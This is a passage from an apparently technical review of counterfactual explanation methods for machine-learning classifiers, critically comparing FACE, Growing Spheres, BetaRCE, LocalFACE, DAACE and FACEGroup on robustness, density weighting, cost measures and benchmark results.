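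BetaRCE defines "enough" statistically. Let δ be the smallest acceptable chance that a newly retrained model agrees, and α the required confidence that the true chance is at least δ. BetaRCE starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for this chance, then adds 1 to the first parameter for each model that agrees and 1 to the second for each that disagrees. A point passes if the resulting distribution puts a probability of at least α on values above δ. With 32 models and α = 0.95, a point fails at δ = 0.9 if even one model disagrees, but passes at δ = 0.8 with up to two disagreements.

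Stępka and colleagues tested neural networks after three kinds of change: a new architecture, a random resampling of the training data ("bootstrap") and a new random starting point ("seed"). The table gives the share of counterfactuals that kept their class. BetaRCE started from counterfactuals that Growing Spheres had found.

| Data set and change | Growing Spheres | FACE | BetaRCE, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
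| Diabetes, architecture | 93.9% | 86.9% | 97.5% |
| Diabetes, bootstrap | 85.2% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Diabetes, seed | 85.3% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| HELOC, architecture | 86.2% | 82.9% | 93.5% |
| HELOC, bootstrap | 79.4% | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| HELOC, seed | 75.2% | 71.7% | 90.2% |

FACE did worse than Growing Spheres in all six comparisons, even though its counterfactuals were closer to real data. This weakens the claim that counterfactuals close to real data are more likely to survive a change of model. A real record can lie close to the decision boundary, and unless the user sets a high minimum confidence, FACE may return one that a small change to the model would reclassify.

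Growing Spheres may have had an accidental advantage in this test. The ratio of its ℓ1 to its ℓ2 distances, 2.3 on the diabetes data and 3.9 on HELOC, suggests that the test used only the method's first step, as tests with the CARLA version did. That step tends to overshoot the boundary, which leaves a margin if the boundary moves. A more accurate search for the nearest point would leave a smaller margin.

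BetaRCE's counterfactuals are more reliable but farther from x. On HELOC, protecting against resampled training data increased the average ℓ1 distance from 2.78 to 4.50, and the result still fell slightly short of the 90% target. RobX, an older repair method that moves a counterfactual to where the model's predictions are stable, reached 95.7% in the same test at a distance of 3.94, but only 81.4% with another setting. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) treats the same problem as a balance between several objectives.

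BetaRCE's guarantee covers only the kinds of change the user specified in advance. The method also requires retraining the model dozens of times, which the lender could do but the applicant could not.

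## What the graph's shortest path measures, and when it fails

A FACE counterfactual is a real record, so it rarely lies in a region without supporting data. Whether the path to it follows dense data depends on the graph, because the graph's shortest path only estimates the density-weighted length that Poyiadzi and colleagues set out to minimise. The estimate can be very good, but it can be useless when there are too few records, too many features or badly chosen edges. One way of counting path length even reverses the preference for dense data.

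### When the graph distance approaches the true length

FACE's mathematical support comes from Sajama and Orlitsky, who proved that the lengths of shortest paths on a suitably built graph approach the true density-weighted length as the sample grows. Alamgir and von Luxburg note that this holds for ε-graphs when a kernel estimate replaces the unknown density.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in Alamgir and von Luxburg's proof of a related result. We can cut the best possible curve from x to the counterfactual into pieces slightly shorter than the longest edge the graph allows. If the records are dense enough, one lies very close to each cut, and each of these records has an edge to the next. The graph therefore contains a path nearly as short as the best curve. It can't contain a much shorter one, because every path in the graph is itself a curve.

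For this to work, ε has to shrink as the sample grows, so that the density barely changes along any edge. It also has to stay larger than the gaps between neighbouring records, or the graph becomes disconnected. Suppose an edge 0.5 long crosses a region with a density of 0.1, except for an island in the middle, 0.1 wide, with a density of 0.6. FACE checks only the midpoint and gives the edge a weight of 0.26 (using −log p, as before), but the true integral is 0.97. Collecting more records without shrinking ε would leave this edge in the graph with the same wrong weight. Checking the density at several points along each edge would mostly fix this.

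The theory also assumes a smooth density that stays above some positive minimum throughout one connected region, so it doesn't cover the completely empty gaps that FACE is supposed to avoid. If ε is smaller than the gap, no edge crosses it and FACE works as intended. If ε is larger, the result depends on the density estimate inside the gap, and −log p is a mild penalty. At an estimated density of 0.001, the weight per unit of length is 6.9, only 13.5 times the weight at a density of 0.6. Crossing a gap 0.05 wide then adds as much weight as travelling 0.68 through data with a density of 0.6, so the shortest path would often cross the gap.

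Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only continuous features, although one can still run FACE on discrete ones. Even perfect convergence would show only that the graph matches the chosen formula, not that the formula measures how hard it is for a person to change.

### Counting hops favours sparse data

A natural way to simplify the graph is to ignore the weights and look for the route with the fewest edges, or hops. In a k-nearest-neighbour graph, this has the opposite effect to the one FACE is meant to have. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that, as the sample grows, the smallest number of hops between two records approaches a constant multiple of

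∫ p(γ(t))^(1/d) · |γ′(t)| dt

along the path that makes this integral smallest, where d is the number of features. The weight rises with the density, so the path avoids dense data.

The reason is that a record in a sparse region has to reach farther to find its k neighbours. Its edges are longer, and a path made of long edges needs fewer of them. Suppose there are 10,000 records with two features, and k = 47. Where the density is 0.6, the 47th neighbour is about 0.05 away. Where the density is 0.15, it is about 0.10 away. Now compare a direct route through the dense region with a longer detour through the sparse one:

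| | Direct route, dense data | Detour, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Density | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Longest typical edge | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hops | 20 | 16 |
| Length weighted by −log p | 0.51 | 3.04 |
| Length multiplied by p | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The detour has fewer hops than the direct route, although it is 60% longer and its density-weighted length is six times as large. With two features and a fourfold difference in density, any detour up to twice as long as the direct route would have fewer hops.

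FACE doesn't have this problem, because its weights include the length of each edge, but the problem matters for methods built on FACE. *FACEGroup*, by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, uses FACE's graph to explain decisions about whole groups and lists the number of hops as one possible measure of cost. Its graph caps every edge at the same length ε, so hop counts roughly follow ordinary distance and don't favour dense or sparse regions. In a nearest-neighbour graph, the path with the fewest hops would run through sparse data.

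The last row of the table shows a more serious mistake. Fragkathoulas and colleagues print an edge's weight as its length multiplied by the density at its midpoint, as does an earlier version of the work, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), *FGCE*. This reverses FACE's weighting and penalizes routes through dense regions. In the loan example with ε = 0.40, the edge from x to the isolated customer D would have a weight of only 0.035, while the short edge from x to A would have a weight of 0.09, so the search would return D. One of the two weights that Small and colleagues print for LocalFACE has the same fault, although LocalFACE first removes edges whose average density is too low.

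### More features, worse estimates

All versions of FACE must estimate where the data are dense, which gets harder with each added feature. If the records are spread evenly over a cube with sides of 1, the formula for the volume of a ball gives a lower limit for the distance to a record's 50th-nearest neighbour. The table assumes 10,000 records.

| Features | Distance to the 50th neighbour, at least | Typical distance between two random records |
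|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| 58 | 1.76 | 3.11 |

The neighbours are local with two features, but with 58, the number in the Mashable data, they are more than half as far away as a record picked at random. An edge to such a neighbour isn't a small step, and its length gives little information about the local density. More data would barely help. With d features, halving the distance takes 2^d times as many records, which is 1,024 times as many for ten features.

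Kernel density estimates also become less accurate as the number of features grows. For a smooth density, the mean squared error of a well-tuned estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many records with two features and about 3,200 times as many with ten. The problem is usually milder in real data, because features such as income and savings are correlated and the records occupy only part of the space. But FACE's original plots had two features, so a good result there is weak evidence about a credit file with twenty.

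### How ε and k decide the answer

*Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful account of tuning FACE on real data. It compares FACE with its own method, StEP, which sorts the approved records into clusters and gives the applicant a direction towards each one, with nearer records counting for more. The applicant takes a step, gets new directions, and continues until the classifier approves her. StEP's steps had a length of 1, so a distance threshold of 1 in FACE's ε-graph seemed to be the fair comparison. At that threshold FACE found very few paths, and its success rate was as low as zero on some tasks.

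Paths with several steps began to appear at thresholds between 2 and 3, and Hamer and colleagues chose 3. They warn that a much larger threshold connects almost every pair of points, so the path becomes a single edge from the applicant to the counterfactual. A threshold of 3 was too small for one data set and too large for another. The ranges below cover logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network.

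| Data set | People for whom FACE found a path | Average edges per path |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Default | 45–54% | 1.6–2.2 |
| UCI Adult | 63–64% | 1.7–1.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93–98% | 1.01–1.07 |

On Give Me Some Credit, FACE found a path for almost everyone, but the path was nearly always a single jump. On Credit Card Default, it found no path for about half of the people, and the rest got paths of about two steps. FACE found real records on both datasets, but it didn't give most people a plan made of small steps on either one.

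The number of features probably explains part of the difference. Hamer and colleagues scaled continuous features to a standard deviation of 1. If the d features were independent, two random records would typically be √(2d) apart, which is 4.5 for the 10 features of Give Me Some Credit and 6.9 for the 24 of Credit Card Default. A threshold of 3 is about two thirds of the first distance and less than half of the second.

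Fragkathoulas and colleagues inspect the graph and choose the smallest ε that leaves it highly connected, with few isolated records. Their values ranged from 0.3 on reoffending data to 3.0 on student data. This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't check whether a person could take the steps between connected records.

The loan example shows how arbitrary the result can be for one person. If we add an applicant with an income of 0.60 and savings of 0.20, her sum is 0.80, which puts her 0.141 from the decision boundary, half as far as x. At ε = 0.20 she has no neighbours, so FACE finds no counterfactual for her, although it finds one for x. At ε = 0.32 she gets her first edge, which leads to x, so her only route to a loan begins with halving her income.

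A nearest-neighbour graph avoids isolated records because it connects every record to its k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. An outlier with no route in the ε-graph may therefore get one here that includes a long jump across empty space. The graph still splits into pieces if k is too small. Alamgir and von Luxburg say that k has to be somewhat larger than log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 records, and that k/n must approach zero as the sample grows if the graph is to reflect local conditions. These conditions describe how k should grow with n, so they don't identify the right k for a particular data set.

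### Time, memory and sampling

Dijkstra's algorithm is fast on a graph with few edges. Its running time grows in proportion to |E| + |V| log |V|, where |V| is the number of records and |E| the number of edges. With 100,000 records and 50 edges each, the algorithm takes about 7 million basic operations. If every record has an edge to every other, there are 5 billion edges, which account for almost all of the running time.

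Memory is the tighter limit. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* estimates that a graph of 100,000 records would need close to 80 gigabytes, which matches a full table of 10 billion weights at 8 bytes each. But a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 50 has only about 5 million edges, and storing just those would take about 80 megabytes. Memory grows with the square of the number of records when the program stores the full table, or when ε is so large that most pairs have an edge.

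Sampling the records makes the graph smaller, but it also spreads the records out. If FACE keeps one record in 50, the distance between neighbours grows by a factor of 50^(1/d), where d is the number of features. With two features, the factor is about 7. The user has to increase ε by the same factor to keep the graph connected, and the density at the midpoint of a longer edge is a worse estimate of the density along it. With ten features the factor is only about 1.5, mainly because the neighbours were already far apart. Sampling can also remove the best counterfactual, or the only record that linked an unusual applicant to the rest. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest choosing a subset whose distribution matches the full data, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. This should preserve the overall shape of the data better than a random draw, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular link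 survives.

### LocalFACE: building only the part of the graph that the route needs

Small and colleagues argue that the distance between two records shouldn't matter if the space between them is well populated. A small ε gives a better estimate of the shortest route but divides it into a very large number of steps. Their three-stage method, LocalFACE, therefore uses the density along each edge and builds its graph only around the route.

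1. **Explore.** Starting at x, look up the k nearest records. Choose the one with the highest value of f(xᵢ)/(1 + ‖xᵢ − xₜ‖), where xₜ is the current position and f is the classifier's score for the desired class. This favours a high score close by. Move halfway along the sum of two arrows, one pointing to the chosen record and the other giving the average direction of recent steps. Repeat until the score passes the required threshold. The end point is the counterfactual.
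2. **Exploit.** Go back to x and collect records leading towards the counterfactual. At each step, take the neighbour with the highest product of two numbers: (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the neighbour's direction and the counterfactual's, and the average density along the line to the neighbour. Add edges from each new record to the earlier ones wherever the line between them passes a density test.
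3. **Enhance.** Run Dijkstra's algorithm on this small graph.

(The printed formula for the first stage subtracts a position from the highest score. It only makes sense if one reads it as using the record that has that score.)

The density test has two versions. The strict version requires every point on the line to exceed a minimum density, then weights the edge by its length alone. The result is the shortest path within the permitted region, with no further preference for denser data. The other version requires only the average density to exceed the minimum, but its weight formula, as printed, gives denser edges larger weights. The strict version is therefore safer for anyone implementing the method from the paper.

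LocalFACE can also return a counterfactual that isn't a record, because its exploring stage may move slightly off the data, though every point on its path must stay within ε of some record. However, its greedy search fixes one counterfactual before examining any paths, so it may miss a better one in another direction that FACE would have found by searching the whole graph.

Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on a random forest that uses 22 features, mostly physiological measurements, to predict whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. With k = 50, LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set, in 0.453 seconds on average. The three paths they discuss in detail used between 1.27% and 5.18% of the training data.

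Some of the paths make medical sense. In one, the temperature of a patient with a fever fell and the patient came off mechanical ventilation. In a less convincing path, the patient came off ventilation, the breathing tube was briefly put back at step 6, and the time the patient had already spent in intensive care decreased. Small and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes have to reinsert a tube, but nobody would plan to. The tube reappeared because the path passed through records of different patients, some of whom had one, and the graph did not distinguish setbacks from improvements.

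The rules were also loose: they fixed the patient's sex but let age vary by about 25 years and length of stay by about 11.7 days in either direction. A 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that every patient had a route that was possible in practice. Small and colleagues didn't run FACE on the same patients, so their study can't show how much the local graph gained or lost compared with FACE.

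### DAACE and BayesACE: planning a path over a learned density

Another way to avoid the graph is to learn the density once and then search the whole space. The 2025 paper on path planning calls this approach DAACE (data-agnostic actionable counterfactual explanations). The approach borrows from robotics the idea of planning a short path around obstacles, which here are regions of low density.

DAACE first trains a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple bell-shaped distribution to fit the data and can compute the density at any point. BayesACE instead uses a Bayesian network, which models each feature as depending on a few others. The Bayesian network is easier to inspect, but the version in the paper allows only linear relations between continuous features, so it fits the data less well.

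A path in DAACE consists of straight lines from x through a few free intermediate points to the counterfactual. With n features and v intermediate points, a genetic algorithm has to find n(v + 1) coordinates. It starts with 100 candidate paths, combines and randomly alters them for up to 1,000 generations, and keeps those with the smallest integral of −log p. The end point must pass density and confidence thresholds like those in FACE. A penalty setting discourages paths through sparse regions, as ε does in FACE. The formula still contains −log p, so DAACE shares FACE's problem with densities above 1.

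The authors tested the methods on 15 synthetic data sets with 4 to 54 features. They made these by fitting kernel density estimates to real data sets and drawing new records from the estimates, so they knew the true density and could measure every path against it. They asked for 15 counterfactuals per data set under each of 24 combinations of settings, or 5,400 per algorithm.

DAACE found shorter density-weighted paths than FACE at every penalty level when both used the same normalising flow. Overall, its paths were also shorter than those from a version of FACE that used the true density and the full integral along each edge. This second result means that FACE was limited in this test mainly by having to step from record to record, rather than by a poor density estimate.

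The test made that handicap severe, because FACE's graph had only 1,000 nodes, drawn at random from data sets of about 15,000 to 50,000 records. It also compared the methods on the quantity that DAACE minimises directly. Every FACE path is a chain of straight lines, so a perfect search over freely placed points, given enough of them and the true density, could never do worse than FACE. The result shows that a genetic algorithm with a learned density gets close enough to this ideal to beat a graph built from a small sample of the records. It doesn't show whether DAACE would still beat FACE if the graph included all the records, or whether people would find DAACE's paths easier to follow.

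BayesACE did less well, and its average advantage over FACE with a normalising flow was not statistically significant. BayesACE found shorter paths when the penalty was low, while FACE found shorter ones when the penalty was high or the counterfactual had to lie in a very dense region. An accurate density estimate matters most in those last two settings. The paper suggests that BayesACE sometimes failed to find a good counterfactual because its density estimate was too crude.

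A test on environmental data for 3,142 US counties gave the same pattern. The goal was to move a county up two of seven quality categories. BayesACE found shorter paths at penalties of 3 and 5, and FACE did at 10 and 15. The true density of the county data is unknown, so the paper measured the paths with the normalising flow that FACE had used to find them, which favoured FACE. The penalty could also change the advice. For Los Angeles County, FACE proposed a small improvement in social and economic conditions at lower penalties, but predicted a decline at 10 and 15.

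The version of FACE that infers density from edge lengths was the weakest method in almost every setting. This fits the argument that edge lengths carry little information when there are many features. But the test used an infinite ε so that every pair of records had an edge, and the original weight formula contains ε^d. The code must have used some other number in the formula, so the result may not apply to FACE as originally described.

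At the lowest penalty, the best path was a straight line from x to the counterfactual, and at higher penalties it usually needed only one or two intermediate points. If that holds more widely, the chains of records in FACE's graph are long mostly because ε is small, and density changes the route's direction only once or twice. A user who wants many small steps could divide DAACE's straight lines into pieces, but the pieces would add no information about the order of the changes.

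### FACEGroup: finding the people whom no route serves

The graph can also show which people have no route to any counterfactual, which a search for one person's counterfactual leaves open. Fragkathoulas and colleagues call a counterfactual feasible for x if some path in the graph leads from x to it. As in FACE, rules remove the edges that would require an impossible change, such as a different race or a lower age.

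Such rules, together with ε, split the graph into components, which are sets of records with no edges from one set to another. A person can only reach counterfactuals in her own component. If it contains no approved record, she has no feasible counterfactual. Even if it does, the directions of the edges may prevent her from reaching it, so an auditor has to trace the paths and not just check which component she is in.

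FACEGroup then looks for a small set of counterfactuals that serves a whole group. One version of the problem fixes the number of counterfactuals and the maximum cost, and maximises the number of people served. The other fixes the share of people to be served and minimises the highest cost among them. Both are hard to solve exactly on large graphs, so the paper also offers a fast approximation. For the first problem, it repeatedly adds the counterfactual that serves the most people not yet served, which guarantees serving at least 63% as many people as the best possible set would.

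In an audit of income predictions on the Adult data, with ε = 0.4, the women with unfavourable predictions fell into three components and the men into five. It took at least 9 counterfactuals to serve all the women and 12 to serve all the men. The greatest distance anyone had to travel was at least 0.93 for the women and 1.04 for the men. Fragkathoulas and colleagues conclude that the men needed a wider variety of changes. They also report that the largest component in each group consisted of Black people and had the greatest distance.

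The audit leaves out people who have no feasible counterfactual, who are arguably the worst off. This is a serious gap, because if the rules or ε excluded more women than men, the women's figures could look better for that reason alone. An auditor should report the share of each group that has no feasible counterfactual alongside the other results.

Group size also affects the greatest distance, because a maximum tends to rise as a group gets larger, even if its members are no worse off on average. The largest components would therefore tend to show the greatest distances even if the classifier treated all groups equally. The labels are puzzling too, because most of the people in the Adult data are white, yet the paper doesn't describe any of the components it discusses as white.

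The paper also compares FACEGroup with two other methods for explaining decisions about groups, AReS and GLOBE-CE. On Adult, with all rules applied, FACEGroup's counterfactuals reached 100% coverage, against 15.68% for AReS and 0.24% for GLOBE-CE. But coverage here means having an allowed connection in FACEGroup's own graph, from which FACEGroup chooses its counterfactuals. With only the ε rule applied, GLOBE-CE's coverage rose to 84.56%, so most of its failures came from the rules about which features may change rather than from a lack of nearby data.

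"No feasible counterfactual" can therefore mean that the rules forbid every route, that the data contain no similar person who succeeded, or that ε is slightly too small. An auditor can distinguish these cases by rebuilding the graph without the rules and then with a larger ε. If a person gains a route only when the rules are removed, the obstacle is a restricted feature such as race or age. If a small increase in ε is enough, the obstacle may just be a missing record.

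## How the outputs compare in distance, cost, data support and speed

Several later papers use the versions of Growing Spheres and FACE in the software library CARLA. In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) compared 11 methods, including these two, on three data sets: Adult (45,222 people, income above $50,000), Give Me Some Credit (150,000 borrowers, financial distress within two years) and COMPAS (10,000 defendants, risk of reoffending). For each data set, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, then looked for a counterfactual for everyone who got an unfavourable prediction.

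Several of the methods can't handle a feature with more than two categories, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced each one to its most common value and everything else. Nationality, for example, became "US" or "non-US". They used these measures:

- ℓ0 cost is the share of features that change, and ℓ1 cost is the sum of the changes divided by the number of features.
- yNN measures data support. It is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest records that the classifier also puts in the desired class.
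- Redundancy counts unnecessary changes. The library resets one feature at a time to its original value and counts the resets that leave the prediction favourable.
- Constraint violation counts changes to features that the user had fixed, such as age.
- Success is the share of people whose counterfactual really gets the desired prediction.
- Time is the average number of seconds per counterfactual.

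The results for the neural network were:

| Data set and method | yNN | Redundant changes | Forbidden changes | Success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Growing Spheres | 0.30 | 3.77 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Adult, FACE (ε-graph) | 0.65 | 5.19 | 1.45 | 99% | 4.36 |
| Adult, FACE (nearest neighbours) | 0.60 | 5.11 | 1.41 | 100% | 4.31 |
| Credit, Growing Spheres | 0.40 | 6.64 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.01 |
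| Credit, FACE (ε-graph) | 0.99 | 8.06 | 0.99 | 100% | 19.44 |
| Credit, FACE (nearest neighbours) | 0.98 | 9.00 | 0.98 | 100% | 15.87 |
| COMPAS, Growing Spheres | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, FACE (ε-graph) | 0.94 | 3.71 | 1.55 | 99% | 0.45 |
| COMPAS, FACE (nearest neighbours) | 0.94 | 3.83 | 1.63 | 100% | 0.44 |

FACE had better data support on all three data sets, while Growing Spheres was much faster and made fewer redundant and forbidden changes. The rankings were the same with logistic regression, although the gap in yNN on COMPAS was smaller, at 0.60 against 0.97. Several of these numbers are less informative than they seem.

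### What yNN measures

Written out, the measure is

yNN = 1 − (1/nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |f(eᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|,

where eᵢ is one of the n counterfactuals, xⱼ is one of its k = 5 nearest records, and f is 1 for a favourable prediction and 0 otherwise. Every neighbour with an unfavourable prediction lowers the score by 1/nk.

Whether a score is good depends on how common favourable predictions are. On Give Me Some Credit, 93% of borrowers avoided financial distress, so five records picked at random would score roughly 0.93. FACE's 0.98 is only a little better. Growing Spheres' 0.40 is far worse than random, probably because its counterfactuals lie near the boundary, among the few people with unfavourable predictions. On Adult, only 24% of people have high incomes, so 0.30 is not much better than random, while FACE's 0.60 to 0.65 is a clear improvement. COMPAS falls in between, with 65% of defendants in the favourable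 class.

FACE's score may be inflated because FACE returns a record from the data, and the formula doesn't exclude that record from its own five nearest neighbours. If the library counts the record, FACE can't score below 0.2. Excluding it would lower the ε-graph's score from 0.65 to about 0.56 on Adult and from 0.94 to about 0.93 on COMPAS, so FACE would still be well ahead.

A more basic problem is that yNN ignores how far away the neighbours are. The loan example has only five records, so we use k = 2. The nearest counterfactual, (0.50, 0.50), scores 0.5, with D and A as its nearest records. Record C also scores 0.5 if it counts as its own neighbour. An input with the maximum income and savings, (1, 1), scores a perfect 1 because its two nearest records are the approved customers D and C. But even the closer of them is 0.64 away, so no customer in the data closely resembles this applicant.

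The rest of the CARLA results suggest that this matters in practice. DiCE, which follows the classifier's gradient, had a yNN score of 0.71 on Adult with the neural network, higher than either version of FACE. Pawelczyk and colleagues class it among the methods that treat features as independent. REVISE and CEM-VAE, which use an autoencoder to make their counterfactuals realistic, scored 0.20 and 0.12, lower than Growing Spheres. A counterfactual seems to score highly on yNN if it is well inside the desired class, whether or not it resembles anyone in the data.

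DiCE also made fewer redundant and forbidden changes than FACE on Adult, and it took 0.13 seconds. But DiCE needs gradients, which a black box doesn't provide, and it doesn't give the applicant a route. The route is the main reason to use FACE, and none of CARLA's measures covers it.

### A second test of data support

Duong, Li and Xu (2021) also ran both methods in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, while testing their own method, ProCE, a genetic algorithm that tries to respect causal relations between features. They trained two neural networks on each of four data sets (Adult, the law-school data, measurements of Tuscan grapes and an artificial set with three features), which gives eight comparisons between Growing Spheres and FACE.

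Their measure IM1 uses two autoencoders, one for the counterfactual's new class and one for its old class. It divides the first autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual by the second's. A low value means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its old one. FACE had the lower value in six of the eight comparisons. A related measure, IM2, compares the new class's autoencoder with one for all the data. Each method did better on IM2 in four comparisons.

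FACE's advantage is therefore much less clear when measured with autoencoders. This may be because autoencoders reconstruct typical records best, and FACE can return unusual ones.

Duong and colleagues also checked whether each counterfactual obeyed simple causal rules. On Adult, the person couldn't get younger, and more education had to come with a higher age. FACE's counterfactuals obeyed the rules more often than those from Growing Spheres in six of the eight comparisons. With the smaller network on Adult, the rates were 92% for FACE and 70% for Growing Spheres. With the larger network, both rates were 76%. FACE can break the rules even though it returns a real record, because that record can belong to someone younger than the applicant.

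These results seem fragile, since changing the network eliminates a gap of 22 points. The significance tests are also odd. On the artificial data, Duong and colleagues report a significant difference between the success rates of ProCE and Growing Spheres (p = 0.034), although the table gives 100.00% for both.

### Unneeded and forbidden changes

In the loan example, record C's increase in income from 0.30 to 0.35 is redundant, because with C's savings of 0.75 the applicant would get the loan at her original income. FACE can't drop this change, because no customer has an income of 0.30 and savings of 0.75. The nearest counterfactual, (0.50, 0.50), has no redundant changes, since resetting either feature to its original value lowers the sum to 0.80.

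A counterfactual deep inside the desired class can usually lose any one of its changes and stay there, so it tends to score worse on redundancy and better on yNN. FACE made 9.00 redundant changes on Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, so almost any one change could be undone without leaving the desired class. The library resets only one feature at a time, so it doesn't test whether the applicant could skip all nine together.

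The redundancy figures for Growing Spheres probably reflect CARLA's code more than the published method, because CARLA's version seems to leave out the second step.

More surprisingly, nearly every FACE counterfactual on Give Me Some Credit changed the applicant's age, which was supposed to stay fixed. Age is the only fixed feature in that dataset, so a counterfactual can have at most one violation, and FACE averaged 0.98 to 0.99. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their version of FACE can fix only binary features, which explains the changes in age.

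It doesn't explain the other two data sets. On Adult, the fixed features are age, sex and race. Age can account for at most 1 of the 1.45 forbidden changes per person, so the rest must be changes of sex or race, which the library codes as binary. On COMPAS, FACE made about 1.6 forbidden changes per person, and these must also include many changes of sex or race. The library is supposed to prevent such changes by removing the relevant edges from the graph.

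The ε-graph's figures are especially hard to understand. The graph joins only records within 0.25 of each other. If the code stores sex as 0 or 1, a man and a woman are at least 1 apart, so no edge could connect them, even without a rule against changing sex. Either the code used different distances from those in the paper, or it returned records that the graph doesn't connect to the applicant.

The original FACE can forbid any of these steps through its conditions function. Enforcing these rules would remove many edges, so FACE's success rates of 99% and 100% are probably higher than they would be with the rules in place. Growing Spheres leaves fixed features out of its search, so it should have made no forbidden changes. Its averages of 0.03 to 0.17 are small, but Pawelczyk and colleagues don't explain them.

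### Speed

Based on the rounded times, Growing Spheres was about 45 times as fast as FACE on COMPAS, over 400 times as fast on Adult and more than 1,500 times as fast on Give Me Some Credit. The gap widens with the number of records because FACE searches a graph of them, while Growing Spheres does not use the data.

Duong and colleagues got a very different result. FACE was faster than Growing Spheres in four of their eight comparisons, and neither method took more than about 2.2 times as long as the other. On Adult, FACE took 9 to 11 seconds and Growing Spheres took 6.5 seconds. Growing Spheres took 0.01 seconds on the same data set in the CARLA test, and a difference of several hundred times must come mostly from the code, the settings or which steps were timed.

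FACE's running time can depend on whether the program builds a new graph for each person. A lender could build the graph once and reuse it, as Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest, which would make each later search much faster. Neither paper states whether its times include building the graph.

Memory may have affected the CARLA times as well. A full table of edge weights for 150,000 records would take about 180 gigabytes, and Pawelczyk and colleagues used a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so their code must have stored only some of the edges or used only some of the records. With fewer records, FACE runs faster but has fewer counterfactuals to choose from.

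For a true black box, the number of queries may matter more than computing time. Suppose a remote classifier takes a tenth of a second per query. Guerrero and Rojas found that Growing Spheres averaged between about 3,000 and 139,000 queries, depending on the data set, which would take between five minutes and almost four hours per applicant. FACE would need about 75 minutes to query every record in Adult, but it could reuse the results for every other applicant. Growing Spheres might still be faster for a single applicant, but FACE would almost certainly be faster for a thousand.

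### Whether these tests ran the published methods

Pawelczyk and colleagues searched a grid of settings for FACE and chose k = 50 to best balance success and cost, and a radius of 0.25 to best balance high yNN and low cost. For Growing Spheres, they widened the shell by 0.02 at a time, since smaller steps gave similar results more slowly and larger steps gave worse ones. The yNN scores for FACE's ε-graph therefore partly reflect a radius chosen for high yNN, and a user who has to guess the radius may get worse results.

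The step size also differs between papers. Laugel and colleagues originally used 0.001, while the tests of C-CHVAE, the autoencoder method that searches in shells, used 0.1. Growing Spheres can overshoot the boundary by more when the steps are larger, so distances from different papers aren't directly comparable.

Pawelczyk and colleagues write that FACE uses a shortest-path algorithm to find counterfactuals in dense regions, but they leave out a more important detail, which is how the edges are weighted. If the code only counts edges, the nearest-neighbour version would tend to favour sparse data, even though FACE is meant to favour dense data. The yNN scores can't rule this out, because a record in a sparse part of the desired class can score as well as one in a dense part. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that real records of the desired class tend to have neighbours in that class,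 but much weaker evidence that density weighting helps.

CHARM Lab maintains a newer library, based on CARLA, that grades each method from 0 to 3 by how many of its published results the library reproduces. Growing Spheres and FACE are both at level 0, meaning their code exists but has not been checked this way. New methods now need at least level 1 to enter the library's main benchmark. FACE would be hard to check because its original paper gives almost no numbers to reproduce. CEL, a library from July 2026, covers 14 methods but not Growing Spheres or FACE.

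### Which method is closer

Growing Spheres looks for the nearest counterfactual, so one would expect its counterfactuals to be closer to the original input than FACE's. The CARLA benchmark doesn't settle this, because it reports costs only as plots, and in the text Pawelczyk and colleagues compare each method only with others of its type. They suggest that smarter sampling would greatly lower the cost of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals, and they describe FACE's ℓ1 costs as only slightly higher than those of the best autoencoder methods.

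Other papers often test only one of the two methods. Hamer and colleagues compared FACE with three methods but left out Growing Spheres, while the C-CHVAE paper included Growing Spheres but left out FACE. Combining their figures would be misleading because the two studies scaled the features and chose the people differently.

FACE returns an existing record, so its counterfactual can't be closer than the nearest record with the desired prediction. In the MACE experiments with random forests, that record was roughly five times as far away as necessary on Adult, but barely farther than necessary on COMPAS.

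Growing Spheres doesn't necessarily benefit from this, because it can miss the nearest counterfactual by a wide margin, especially when features are categorical. Duong and colleagues counted how many of the six categorical features in Adult each method left unchanged. Growing Spheres preserved between 1.7 and 3.5, the fewest of any method, while FACE came close to ProCE's average of five. FACE returns a real record, which often shares the applicant's marital status or type of job, whereas a random draw by Growing Spheres matches them only by chance. FACE's counterfactuals could well be closer on data with many categories.

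Anyone who runs the comparison in CARLA should also check how it computes the distances. In the sample results on the *Benchmarking* page of CARLA's documentation, ℓ0 is the number of features changed, whereas the paper divides that count by the total number of features. The ℓ2 column appears to contain the squared distance. It lists 4.04 in the first row, where the changes sum to 4.35 and none exceeds 1.00. The squares of those changes can therefore sum to at most 4.35, so the straight-line distance can be at most √4.35, or about 2.09.

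Squaring the distances exaggerates the gap between the methods. In the loan example, C is 1.6 times as far from the applicant as the nearest counterfactual, but its squared distance is 2.6 times as large.

### How the choice of measure decides the ranking

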